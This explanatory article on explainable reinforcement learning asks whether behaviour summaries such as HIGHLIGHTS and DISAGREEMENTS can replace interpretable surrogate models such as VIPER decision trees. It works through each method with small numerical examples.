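# Can behaviour summaries replace interpretable surrogate models of a reinforcement learning policy?

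## What do behaviour summaries and surrogate models each explain?

Behaviour summaries and surrogate models are two ways of explaining how a reinforcement learning agent acts. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation. In many current systems the policy is a neural network, and nobody can tell by looking at the network's numbers what it will do.

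A surrogate model is a second, readable model, such as a decision tree, that researchers train to imitate the agent's choices. A behaviour summary, also called a strategy summary or policy summary, is a small set of recordings of the agent itself, chosen to show how it behaves overall. Whether a summary can replace a surrogate model depends on what a person wants to know about the agent.

### States, actions and Q-values

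Suppose a self-driving car is approaching the highway exit it needs. The *state* consists of the car's speed, its lane, the distance to the exit and the surrounding traffic, as the car registers them. In this simplified example, the car has two possible *actions*, leaving the highway or staying on it. After each action, it enters a new state and receives a *reward*, a number its designers set in advance, such as −1 for every minute on the road. The *return* is the total reward over the trip, and training adjusts the policy towards higher returns.

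Researchers usually model a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines this in the usual way, as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. A policy π is deterministic if it assigns one action to each state, π(s) = a, and stochastic if it assigns a probability to each action in a given state, π(a|s).

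The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Suppose the destination is 10 minutes away by the exit and 25 minutes away if the car misses it. Leaving then has a Q-value of −10 and staying has one of −25. At a junction in town, a left turn and a right turn might have Q-values of −10 and −11. The gap between the best and worst Q-values (15 at the exit, 1 at the junction) is a common measure of *state importance*, which is how much the choice of action matters. The comparison of the exit with the junction comes from *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018), whose algorithm uses this gap to decide which moments to show.

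Users can understand a reinforcement learning policy directly when it has few states and actions. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that stores its Q-values in a table, where a user can look up a state and see why one action is better than another. A real car combines speed, weather and road conditions with readings from cameras, lidar and radar, which produces too many combinations to store in a table. A neural network replaces the table, so the user can no longer look up a state.

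### One decision or the whole policy

A local explanation of an agent accounts for one decision, while a global explanation describes the whole policy. Local techniques include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the choice, and counterfactuals, used in *STACHE* (2025), which explain why the agent took one action and not another. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) illustrates the difference between local and global explanations with an agent that recommends medical treatment. A local explanation gives the reasons it prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient, and a global summary shows a range of patients with the treatment the agent would assign to each.

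Both surrogate models and behaviour summaries are global, but they get there differently.

To build a surrogate, researchers run the agent, record the action it takes in each state it meets, and train a classifier to predict the action from the state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes this as imitation learning, with the network as the expert and the surrogate as the learner. VIPER, a 2018 method, produces decision trees this way. For the car, one branch might be "if the exit is less than 500 metres away and the right lane is free, leave the highway".

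*Fidelity* is the share of states in which the surrogate picks the same action as the original policy. A surrogate can earn the same return as the policy and still have low fidelity. For example, if left and right turns lead home equally fast, a tree that always turns left earns the same return as a network that always turns right, but disagrees with it at every junction. The tree is useless as an account of the network even though it drives just as well.

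A surrogate also differs from a policy that was readable from the start, even though the two can look identical. Some researchers train a decision tree to act in the environment directly. Reading that tree can be laborious, but the reader sees the policy itself. With a surrogate, the original network still chooses the actions. Milani and colleagues grant that surrogates can reach reasonable performance and fidelity, but point out that the user still reads an approximation. *TREX* (2026) likewise distinguishes intrinsic methods, which restrict the agent to a form that people can understand, from post-hoc methods, which interpret an opaque agent after its training. Surrogates and summaries are both post-hoc, so both leave the original network choosing the actions.

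Amir and Amir formally define a behaviour summary as a set of k trajectories, T = ⟨t₁, …, tₖ⟩, chosen from records of the agent acting. Each trajectory consists of l consecutive states and the actions the agent took in them. They limit k because viewers have limited time and attention. They prefer trajectories to single states because one second of driving is hard to interpret without what came before and after. They compare the summary to the highlight videos that sports scouts make of players, except that a summary should also include the agent's failures.

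Summaries and surrogates can therefore go wrong in different ways. A summary shows only actions the agent really took, so it is faithful in the states it covers, but it contains nothing about other states. A surrogate gives an action for any state, but some of those actions differ from what the agent would do. A summary can also mislead people even though its clips are real. Amir and Amir imagine one that shows only a car cruising down an open highway, which is accurate but almost worthless to somebody who wants to know what happens when another car cuts in.

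### The argument for showing behaviour

Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne first set out strategy summarisation as a research problem of its own in two position papers, *Agent Strategy Summarization* (2018) and a longer journal version a year later. In both, a summary communicates what the agent does in selected scenarios "rather than conveying its underlying decision-making model". Their examples of such a model are a decision tree and the coefficients of a logistic regression.

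Amir and colleagues argue for behaviour summaries because people find it hard to work out how a system will actually behave from its design and logic. Research they cite found that people's mental models of the systems they use are incomplete and unstable, and that people are poor at using these models to predict what a system will do. Agents may also represent the world in terms that no human driver would use. A complete list of what the agent does in every state would be too long to read. With a well-chosen set of scenes, viewers don't have to infer the agent's behaviour from its logic, at least in those scenes.

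This argument supports summaries more strongly than it counts against surrogates, because a small decision tree also shortens the list of states, and a person who follows one branch arrives at a definite action. Neither position paper tested whether people do better with the tree or with the scenes.

The three researchers described summaries as complementary to existing work on explanation and did not claim that they should replace anything. In the 2019 paper they suggested combining the two, for instance by attaching explanations of single decisions to the scenes in a summary. They mostly contrasted summaries with local explanations, which justify one decision after the fact, whereas a summary tells people beforehand what to expect. Amir and colleagues' only remark in 2018 about readable models of complete decision-making was that the existing ones did not deal with sequences of decisions.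 That was close to true at the time, since only two of the surrogate policies in Saulières's table date from before 2018. The claim that summaries can replace surrogates is therefore stronger than anything in the papers that founded the approach, and those papers predate most of the surrogates in question.

The 2018 paper did not clearly distinguish behaviour summaries from surrogate models. It recommended video for a robot or a car, but suggested that text might be better for an agent that gives investment advice, typically in the form of rules that apply to sets of states. A list of such rules is hard to distinguish from a surrogate model. The 2019 version drops the rules and summarises the investment agent with plots of financial trends, with the agent's action beside each.

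Both papers divide summarising into three parts: extracting the states worth showing, representing them, and providing an interface. The representation has to suit the user. A search-and-rescue robot, for example, may act on raw sensor data, while its operator needs a map and the likelihood of a collapse in each area. The interface bears on whether summaries can replace surrogate models, because a fixed set of clips is not meant to answer every question. An automatic summary may skip the region of states that a user cares about. Both papers therefore argue that users should be able to ask for different scenes and query the policy directly about a situation they describe.

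### How surveys classify the two methods

Saulières's survey of more than 250 papers up to 2024, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026, classes both behaviour summaries and surrogate models as explanations of the policy. It sorts methods first by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of actions or a single action) and then by how they explain it. It lists surrogate models under "interpretable policy", along with policies that are readable by design, and puts behaviour summaries under a separate heading.

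The survey counts 34 works on surrogate models and 54 on policies that are readable by design. Decision trees are the most common surrogates, with 17 works, ahead of graphs with nine and programs with five. Rules and equations have two each. (These groups add up to 35, one more than the stated total.)

The 29 policy summaries fall into four groups: 13 works that present sequences of states and actions, eight that present critical states, six that use SHAP, and two that compare policies. The SHAP works are a poor fit. SHAP is a feature-attribution method, which estimates how much each input feature contributed to the output, and a chart of these estimates contains no recorded behaviour. Of the eight works on critical states, three pick out the moments that most affected the agent's training, and one supplies counterexamples for formal verification. Excluding these four and the six SHAP works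 leaves 19 that summarise behaviour in the sense defined above.

These figures measure how much researchers have written about each idea, not which idea works better. Work on both has continued since the survey's cutoff. The 2026 Voronoi paper distils opaque policies into readable ones, and *Know your Trajectory* (2025) analyses an agent's trajectories by their importance.

Other surveys classify these methods differently, and Saulières acknowledges that the field has no agreed taxonomy. Milani and colleagues put surrogate trees under "feature importance", together with saliency maps, because a tree shows which features led to a single action. They put summaries under "policy-level" explanations, which describe behaviour over the long term. On this view the two methods hardly compete, since a tree doesn't show the agent's plans or subtasks. Saulières concedes that a surrogate can also explain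 single actions, but classifies it by its main product, a readable form of the entire policy from which any single action can be explained.

Both descriptions seem right, depending on how a person uses the tree. Tracing one branch gives a local explanation, and studying the whole tree gives a global one if the tree is small enough. The surveys also classify some hybrids differently. An abstract policy graph, for example, merges similar states into a node, labels the node with the agent's action, and links the nodes by the probability of moving from one to another. Saulières classifies it as a surrogate model, while Milani and colleagues classify it as a summary.

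### Four things a person might want to know

Behaviour summaries and surrogate models supply different information, so what it means for one to replace the other depends on the purpose. In 2019, Amir and colleagues proposed several ways to measure whether a summary has worked, and these measures correspond to different purposes. Four purposes come up often: choosing between agents, predicting an agent's actions, understanding why it takes them, and checking its safety.

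A buyer choosing between two self-driving cars needs only a ranking. If she picks the car that performs better, the explanation has succeeded, even if she can't state the rules either car follows. Comparing agents is the least demanding of the four jobs and the most natural one for a summary. But Amitai and Amir (2022) argue in *I Don't Think So* that the usual summaries are of limited use for this.

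The person in the driver's seat needs to know what the car will do next, including in situations that no clip has shown. Researchers test this kind of prediction by describing a new situation and asking people which action they expect. They can also give the summary to a learning algorithm instead of a person and measure how much of the policy it recovers, which is known as reconstruction. A surrogate provides a procedure for predicting the action, whereas people who watch clips have to generalise from them and may reach different predictions.

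An engineer who asks why a car left the highway early may want to know the agent's goal, such as saving time or getting away from trucks. Clips of informative situations may well be enough to answer that, and researchers can test this by asking people what the agent values. The engineer may instead want to know which reading triggered the decision. A clip shows the distance to the exit, the free lane and the slow truck all at once, so it doesn't isolate the trigger, whereas a surrogate tree lists its conditions explicitly. But those conditions belong to the tree, and the network may have chosen the same action based on something else.

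Amir and colleagues expected summaries to help authorities and legislators understand autonomous vehicles and perhaps approve them faster. They also listed the discovery of an agent's blind spots as one test of a good summary. A single clip of a car failing to brake for a pedestrian proves that the fault exists, but clips of it braking correctly don't show what it does in other states. An inspector can check every branch of a decision tree and rule out a dangerous action altogether, but this guarantee applies to the network the tree approximates only where the two agree.

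## How does a behaviour summary choose what to show?

A behaviour summary can show only a handful of clips, while an agent may pass through thousands of states in a few dozen runs. Most selection methods score every state and keep the highest-scoring ones. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) lists four criteria in use: how important a state is, how varied the clips are, how often the agent visits the state, and how well someone can reconstruct the policy from the clips. In experiments that the paper cites, people's interpretation of a policy depended heavily on which clips they saw.

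HIGHLIGHTS, the 2018 algorithm by Amir and Amir, chooses what to show by importance alone. Several later methods build on it or are compared against it.

### HIGHLIGHTS step by step

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in a simulator and scores each state by its importance, the gap between the best and worst Q-values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Saulières traces this measure to work by Clouse in 1996. Amir and Amir took it from research on programs that teach other programs, where it had proved useful for choosing when to teach.

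At every step of the simulation, the algorithm does the following:

1. It lets the agent act and adds the new state and action to a running record of the last *l* steps.
2. It computes I(s) from the agent's Q-values.
3. If the summary holds fewer than *k* clips, it admits the state whatever its score. If the summary is full, it admits the state only if I(s) exceeds the lowest score in the summary, and drops the clip with that score.
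4. A few steps after admitting a state, it saves the running record as that state's clip, so that viewers see what came before and after.
5. It considers no other state for a set interval after each admission, which prevents overlapping clips.

Amir and Amir tested the algorithm on agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. For each summary, they ran 50 simulations and kept five clips of 40 states each, with an interval of 50 states between additions to the summary. Each clip shows 29 states before the important one and ten after it. The important states include those in which Pac-Man is very close to a ghost, or has a chance to eat a ghost or a power pellet, which makes ghosts edible for a while.

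The algorithm decides whether to include each state as it arrives and never goes back, which saves running time and memory. The five clips are therefore not always the five highest-scoring moments. Suppose Pac-Man walks towards a ghost, the importance climbs from 5 to 20 over 15 steps, and the lowest score in the summary is 4. The algorithm admits the state that scores 5 and then skips the next 50 or so, including the peak. The clip ends ten states after the one admitted, so it doesn't show the peak either. It also enters the summary with a score of 5 instead of 20, so a moment less important than the peak can replace it later. A version that processed complete recordings could avoid this, and Amir and Amir note that the algorithm is easy to adapt that way.

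### Keeping the clips varied

The most important states often resemble each other, and a viewer learns little more from five narrow escapes from the same ghost than from one. Amir and Amir therefore added a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary and keeps the one with the higher importance score. A moderately important state can stay in the summary because it no longer competes with every other state.

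The following example has two actions and room for two states (k = 2). It ignores the surrounding clips and the interval between admissions.

| State | Q-value of action A | Q-value of action B | Importance | Resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 10 | 2 | 8 | s2 |
| s2 | 10 | 3 | 7 | s1 |
| s3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | s4 |
| s4 | 4 | 3.9 | 0.1 | s3 |

Suppose the states arrive in the order s3, s1, s2, s4. Both algorithms add s3 and s1 because the summary has room. When s2 arrives, HIGHLIGHTS replaces s3 with it because s2's score of 7 is higher than s3's 5, the lowest score in the summary. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares s2 with its closest match, s1, and discards s2 because its score is lower than s1's 8. Neither algorithm adds s4. HIGHLIGHTS keeps s1 and s2, which show nearly the same situation, while HIGHLIGHTS-DIV keeps s1 and s3.

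HIGHLIGHTS keeps s1 and s2 whatever the order, but the result of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV can depend on the order. Amir and Amir present the variant as a change to the comparison only, so presumably it still admits any state until the summary is full. If the order is s1, s2, s3, s4, it admits both s1 and s2. It then rejects s3 and s4, because each is less important than either state it could be compared with. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore keeps the same near-duplicates as HIGHLIGHTS.

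If the states come in the order s3, s4, s1, s2, the summary can keep s4 even though the choice of action there hardly matters. The first two states, s3 and s4, fill the summary. If s1 is slightly closer to s3 than to s4, it replaces s3. The algorithm then compares s2 with s1 and keeps s1, so the summary consists of s1 and s4.

Similar states recur often over 50 simulations, so the algorithm has more chances to replace a weak clip like s4. Even with repetition, s3 can't enter the summary while s1 and s2 fill both places, because its score is too low to replace either.

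The Ms. Pac-Man agents in these experiments computed each Q-value as a weighted sum of seven features, without a neural network. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, later applied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to deep reinforcement learning agents, which use neural networks, and report that it needed only slight adjustments. They preferred it to methods that select clips for reconstructing the policy because it makes no assumptions about how people reason and takes less computation. It had already improved people's understanding of agents in user studies.

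### Which gap to measure

The gap between the best and worst Q-values works less well when an agent has many actions. Amir and Amir point out that the worst action may then be one the agent would never consider. Other methods compare the best Q-value with the average or the second-best. Suppose a car reaches two junctions with four roads each. At junction A the Q-values are 10, 9, 9 and 0, so three roads are good and one is terrible. At junction B they are 10, 4, 4 and 4, so only one road is good.

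| Measure of importance | Junction A | Junction B |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 10 | 6 |
| Best minus average | 3 | 4.5 |
| Best minus second-best | 1 | 6 |

HIGHLIGHTS ranks junction A first, while the other two measures rank junction B first. When there are only two actions, however, all three measures give the same ranking, so switching measures would not change the four-state example.

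Amitai and Amir's version of HIGHLIGHTS uses the gap between the best and second-best actions, a measure they credit to Huber and colleagues. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) use the gap between the best action and the average, which measures how much worse acting at random would be than acting optimally. They call a state critical if this gap exceeds a threshold.

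The best measure depends on what the viewer wants to know. Someone who wants to see how the car chooses between plausible roads learns more from junction B. A safety inspector may care more about junction A, where one wrong turn ruins the trip, a danger that the gap between the best and second-best actions barely reflects.

### Agents that misjudge importance

HIGHLIGHTS calculates a state's importance from the agent's own Q-values, so it may give low scores to states that people would consider important if the agent is poorly trained. For example, a car that has never learned to avoid pedestrians would have almost equal Q-values for braking and driving on at a busy crossing. The crossing would get an importance score near zero, so the summary would leave it out and an inspector wouldn't see the fault they most need to see. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several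 agents, so that the summary doesn't depend on what one agent has learned.

Huang and colleagues instead use the agent's misjudgements as evidence. They show people the states that the policy treats as critical and the action it takes in each, and expect viewers who know the task to compare these with their own judgement. If the car stops for an empty crossing, a viewer may decline to ride in it. If the clips show pedestrians at marked crossings but nobody crossing elsewhere, a passenger may still ride, but prepare to take over when someone steps into the road away from a crossing.

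A state's absence from a summary is informative only if the examples cover the policy's critical states. For their driving experiment, Huang and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 time steps and kept the 1,000 most critical states. They grouped these into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each. The clustering uses all the candidates at once, so, unlike in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the result doesn't depend on the order in which they arrived.

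A situation's absence from the ten examples doesn't prove that the policy overlooks it. The situation may have fallen just below the 10 per cent cut-off, or shared a cluster with a more critical state. Viewers have to work out which other states the policy would treat as critical, and Huang and colleagues name this as the main drawback of their approach.

A summary can also identify critical states without Q-values, by using the entropy of the policy. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. With two actions, it is about 0.69 when each has a probability of 50 per cent, and about 0.06 when the probabilities are 99 and 1 per cent. A state is critical if the entropy is below a threshold, which means that the agent strongly prefers a few actions.

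However, a policy can strongly prefer one action even when little is at stake. A deterministic policy has zero entropy everywhere, even at a junction where left and right are almost equally good. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with Soft Actor-Critic, which rewards an agent for acting as randomly as it can while still earning a high return. Such an agent should strongly prefer one action only where the choice matters. Even then, they found Q-values more reliable, because a policy may learn to exploit quirks of the environment to raise its entropy.

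*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes another substitute, the gap between the highest and lowest scores that a policy network gives to the actions. The same problem arises if these scores are only preferences.

### Frequency, certainty and turning points

HIGHLIGHTS doesn't show how often a situation occurs. If a ghost catches Pac-Man in one clip out of five, the viewer can't tell whether this happened in one game or in all 50. Amir and Amir noticed that participants sometimes justified their choice of agent by citing a specific event. They argue that summaries should show how likely each state is, so that people don't give such events too much or too little weight.

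Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use how often the agent visits a state as one of their criteria. They tested their methods on Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river. One kind of summary shows the states the agent visits most, which are examples of its typical behaviour. Another shows the states it visits least, which may be parts of the game it hasn't explored enough or disasters it has learned to avoid.

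A further criterion is how consistently the agent acts when it returns to a state. Sequeira and Gervasio measure this by the evenness of its actions:

ξ(s) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N

Here p(a) is the share of visits on which the agent took action a, and N is the number of actions. Evenness is the entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With two actions, it is 1 if the agent takes each half the time and about 0.08 if the agent takes one 99 per cent of the time. The agent may need more training or help from a person in states with high evenness. HIGHLIGHTS would often leave out such states, because an agent that takes two actions equally often may also give them similar Q-values.

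Sequeira and Gervasio also look for turning points. A state is a local maximum if its value is at least as high as that of every state the agent has reached from it in one step, and a local minimum if its value is at least as low. In Frogger, a minimum might be a moment of danger in traffic and a maximum the arrival at a lily pad. A search algorithm then finds a likely route from a minimum to a maximum, so the viewer sees the agent get out of trouble in one continuous sequence. In their user study, summaries that showed only good moments or only bad ones could give people false expectations of the agent.

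To keep the clips varied, Sequeira and Gervasio multiply the largest distance between any two clips in a set by the smallest, and choose the set with the highest product. With k = 2 there is only one distance, so the rule chooses the two candidates that are furthest apart. A state's score only affects whether it becomes a candidate, so in the four-state example the rule could choose s2 and s3 instead of s1 and s3 if s2 were slightly further from s3 than s1 is.

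The visit counts behind these measures are most useful when an agent keeps returning to the same states. Sequeira and Gervasio's frog detects one of six things in each of four directions, so there are at most 1,296 states. A car with cameras almost never receives the same image twice, so its designers would have to group similar states before counting them.

### Choosing clips to answer a question

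Someone comparing two agents may learn little from two separate summaries. If both agents are competent, HIGHLIGHTS may pick the same kinds of states for each, and both may act the same way in them. Amitai and Amir designed the DISAGREEMENTS algorithm to find states where two agents choose different actions.

The algorithm runs one agent, the Leader, and checks in every state what the other, the Disagreer, would do. When their choices differ, the Disagreer continues for a fixed number of steps. The simulator then returns to the point of disagreement and the Leader resumes. The agents later swap roles, because the Leader determines which situations come up. In the published experiments, each summary came from ten simulations and contained five disagreements. The Disagreer continued for five steps in Frogger and for ten in a highway driving simulator.

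Many disagreements have no consequences. One car may overtake on the left and the other on the right, after which both continue in the same lane. DISAGREEMENTS therefore ranks each disagreement by how far apart the agents end up:

Im = |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|

Here s_L and s_D are the last states that the Leader and the Disagreer reach. The algorithm rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, and V(s) is the sum of the two agents' estimates of how good state s is. The score is high when the agents agree that one of these last states is good and the other is poor.

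This measure can overlook disagreements about goals. Suppose a cautious car rates its own outcome at 0.9 and a fast car's at 0.4, while the fast car rates its own at 0.9 and the cautious car's at 0.4. Both outcomes total 1.3, so the disagreement scores zero. Amitai and Amir point out that some buyers value safety above all, while others would give up some of it for speed. Such buyers might want to see this disagreement. The measure suits cases where one agent is simply better than the other. Amitai and Amir also tested other measures, but used this one for the summaries in their user studies.

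Users can also choose the clips themselves. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, a system that answers users' queries with demonstrations of the agent's behaviour, so the query replaces an importance score. Users can investigate a situation that the agent misjudges, but only if they think to ask about it. Huber and colleagues regard queries and summaries as complementary, since a summary shows important states without users having to name them.

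### What selection needs instead of a policy model

None of these methods trains an interpretable surrogate of the agent, but they need other information. HIGHLIGHTS and DISAGREEMENTS both require Q-values. Some training methods produce these, while others learn only the value of each state. For the latter, Huang and colleagues suggest trying each action for one step and estimating the Q-values from the results. They say their definitions of a critical state work even for a black box, because the definitions use only the outputs of the policy or the Q-function. However, their clustering compares states by the activity in the network's last hidden layer, so the full procedure needs access to that layer.

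The methods also need a simulator or a log of past behaviour. HIGHLIGHTS can work with any simulator that runs the agent, but DISAGREEMENTS needs one that can return to an earlier state, which is impossible with a real car in traffic. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that find important states in recorded trajectories. Their accuracy depends on the quality of the recordings, and they have limited ability to judge states the recordings don't contain. Sequeira and Gervasio add that data recorded during training can capture the challenges an agent met while learning, but data recorded afterwards represents the finished policy better.

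Some of these methods also fit models. Among the methods in the 2025 survey, EDGE fits a statistical model that relates states to rewards, and the Deep State Identifier learns to predict returns. Sequeira and Gervasio estimate how likely the agent is to take each action in each state, which amounts to a crude model of the policy. The viewer never studies these models. If one is wrong, the summary may include an uninformative clip, but the clip still shows what the agent did.

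Methods that aim for variety also need a measure of similarity, and the right one depends on the task. Amir and Amir suggest the ordinary geometric distance between lists of features, while Sequeira and Gervasio mention visual difference or distance in time. With a poor measure, the method can discard a clip the viewer needs. For example, two pictures of a junction may differ only in whether the traffic light is red or green. If the method treats them as duplicates, the viewer sees how the car behaves at only one of the lights.

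Finally, people have to be able to understand the clips. Viewers sometimes couldn't tell which part of a clip mattered, so Sequeira and Gervasio made each clip fade in and out around the key moment.

Video may also show viewers things the agent can't see. In Frogger, viewers see the whole road and river, while the agent registers only one thing in each direction. A viewer who watches the frog step in front of an approaching car may conclude it is reckless, when the car was outside its range of vision.

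## How is a surrogate policy built, and how closely does it match the agent?

The simplest way to build a surrogate is to fit a readable model to the agent's recorded states and actions, which is called behavioural cloning. To fit a decision tree, a standard algorithm finds the feature and threshold that best separate the agent's actions, splits the recorded states there, and repeats this on each part until it reaches a set limit.

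Such a tree can reproduce nearly every action in the recording and still crash when it drives the car itself. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama designed VIPER to deal with this problem, and they present it in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). They wanted trees mainly because software can check them for safety, but other researchers use VIPER to make surrogates for people to read.

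### VIPER step by step

VIPER starts with the trained network, its Q-values and an empty set of examples. In each round, it does the following:

1. It runs the current policy for several episodes and records the states. The current policy is the original network in the first round, and the most recent tree after that.
2. It labels each recorded state with the action the network would take there, whatever the tree did.
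3. It adds these examples to the ones from all earlier rounds.
4. It draws a new sample from the whole collection. An example's chance of selection is proportional to the weight w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a). Here V(s) is the return the network can expect from state s under its own policy, so the weight is what it would lose by taking the worst action once.
5. It fits a decision tree to the sample.

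After the last round, VIPER tests all the trees and keeps the best one. Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten recorded runs each to copy a network that plays the Atari game Pong.

The first three steps come from DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an older method that gives every example the same weight. VIPER adds the weighted sampling in step 4.

### Why the tree has to drive

If the agent always keeps the car in the middle of its lane, the recording contains no examples of a car near the edge. A tree that takes one bend slightly too wide then reaches a state its examples don't cover, and it may choose a bad action and drift further out. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, describe this as covariate shift, where the states in the training data differ from those the tree meets when it acts. In VIPER's second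 round, the first tree steers the car to the edge of the lane and the network supplies the action that would bring it back, which gives the next tree an example of how to recover.

Even a low error rate makes a disagreement likely over many steps. Suppose a tree agrees with the network in 95 per cent of states and its errors are independent of each other. The chance that it gets through 100 steps without disagreeing is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. With 99 per cent agreement, the chance is about 37 per cent. Real errors aren't independent, since one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the tree makes more, though many disagreements do no harm.

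Al-Tamari and Kadour get examples of recovery without running the tree, by adding random noise to the network's actions during recording. The noise pushes the network close to failure, so the recordings show how it recovers. This is simpler, but random noise doesn't necessarily lead to the same states as the tree's own mistakes. VIPER also has to query the network on new states throughout training. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, see this as the main drawback of VIPER and similar methods, because it rules out working from a fixed set of recordings.

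The states the surrogate tree reaches when it drives matter if the tree will replace the network, or if someone wants to forecast a whole trip by running the tree in a simulator. If the network keeps driving and a person only wants to know its next action, the relevant states are the agent's visited distribution, which is the states the agent reaches when it acts, weighted by how often it reaches them.

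A small tree may not have room for both sets of states. Vos and Verwer show this in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) with Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent must cross slippery ice to a goal while avoiding holes. They limited trees to a depth of three, meaning at most three comparisons before an action and at most eight leaves (the endpoints that name an action). They rescaled returns so that acting at random scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1. On a 12-by-12 grid, VIPER's tree scored 0.19, while a tree they optimised directly for return scored 0.68.

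VIPER's tree used some of its leaves to copy the original policy on the right side of the grid, where that policy often goes but the tree never does. This left too few leaves to avoid the holes on the left. Vos and Verwer count this as wasted capacity, which it is if the tree has to cross the ice itself. But those leaves are still useful to a reader who wants to know what the original policy does, because they describe places that policy visits.

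### The score VIPER shares with HIGHLIGHTS

VIPER's weight is closely related to the importance score that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. For a deterministic policy, V(s) is the Q-value of the action the policy takes. If the agent always takes its highest-valued action, V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a), and therefore

w(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a) = I(s).

HIGHLIGHTS ranks states by this number and shows the top few to a person, while VIPER uses it to set each state's share of a training set. The table compares the two methods on the four states from the HIGHLIGHTS example, assuming that each state occurs once in the data and that the summary has room for two.

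| State | Importance | HIGHLIGHTS | Expected share of VIPER's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 8 | shown | about 40% |
| s2 | 7 | shown | about 35% |
| s3 | 5 | left out | about 25% |
| s4 | 0.1 | left out | about 0.5% |

State s3 is not in the summary, but it makes up a quarter of the training sample. States s1 and s2 are near-duplicates, so including both wastes a place in the summary. They do little harm in a training set, because one branch of a tree can cover both.

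VIPER also accounts for how often a state occurs, which HIGHLIGHTS ignores. If s4 appeared 100 times in the data and the others once each, s4 would make up a third of the sample despite its low importance.

In Pong, weighting the examples made the trees much smaller. A VIPER tree needed 769 nodes (branching points and leaves) to win every point, while a DAgger tree needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues think this is probably because VIPER prioritizes accuracy in the critical states.

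Like HIGHLIGHTS, VIPER relies on the agent's own estimates of how important each state is, so it gives little weight to matching the agent in states whose importance the agent underestimates.

For networks that produce action probabilities but no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability instead. As with entropy, a state can then look important because the network gives one action a much higher probability than the others, even when the choice of action has little effect on the outcome.

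VIPER's weight depends only on the worst action, which the tree may never choose. Dispoto and colleagues base their method, EXPLAIN, on the cost of every action. They use the *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is zero for the action a deterministic agent takes and negative for anything worse. Training maximises

J − ηL,

where J is the average advantage of the surrogate's actions in states from the agent's recordings, L is the squared difference between the action probabilities of the surrogate and the agent, and η sets how much this difference counts. In state s1 of the table, a surrogate that gives the worse action a probability of 10 per cent loses 0.8 from J. In s4, the same error costs 0.01. EXPLAIN therefore copies the agent most carefully where mistakes are expensive. It works from a fixed set of recordings, but as a result it never sees the states that the surrogate's own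 mistakes would lead to.

### Agreeing with the agent and doing as well as the agent

Fidelity measures how often the surrogate agrees with the agent, while return depends on how much reward each disagreement loses. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which the two measures rank surrogates differently. In a version with simpler numbers, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A side door eight steps to the left leads to a reward of 30, and the far right end has a reward of 29.5. The agent walks left and goes through the door.

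A surrogate that always goes left agrees with the agent at nine of its ten steps, but it walks past the door and earns nothing. A surrogate that always goes right agrees at only one step in ten but earns 29.5. DAgger weights all steps equally, so it favours the first surrogate even though the second earns far more.

The arithmetic follows from a general result in the same paper. The return a surrogate loses is the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the steps it takes, where a is the surrogate's action and V and Q are the agent's value functions. Walking past the door loses 30 in a single step. Walking right loses nothing at first, because the agent would still have time to turn round, and then loses 0.5 on the step to the far end.

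But the first surrogate is the better explanation. Someone who reads "always go left" will predict the agent correctly until it reaches the door, while someone who reads "always go right" will be wrong from the start.

Low fidelity can exaggerate the difference between two policies. Dispoto and colleagues tested EXPLAIN on a task where an agent balances a pole on a cart. The agent had 100 numbered actions, several of which produced nearly the same force. If a surrogate picks a different number from the agent but applies nearly the same force, this counts as a disagreement even though the cart moves in nearly the same way. Over six training runs, the version of EXPLAIN that included the advantage achieved a higher average return, with less variation, than one that only copied the agent's probabilities. In a second task, where a car must build momentum to get out of a valley, small errors mattered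 less and copying the probabilities was enough.

A master's seminar paper by Al-Tamari and Kadour (July 2026) shows how two policies can earn the same return but behave differently. Their network balances a pole by applying finely graded forces. They copied it with a tree of depth seven, which kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes. The network holds the pole almost still. The tree can apply only as many different forces as it has leaves, so it keeps switching abruptly between left and right, and the pole swings between two angles. (The paper reports these as about ±0.5 radians, which can't be right, because an episode ends at about ±0.21.) An engineer who relied on the tree to predict the network's behaviour would wrongly expect jerky movements that could wear out a real machine.

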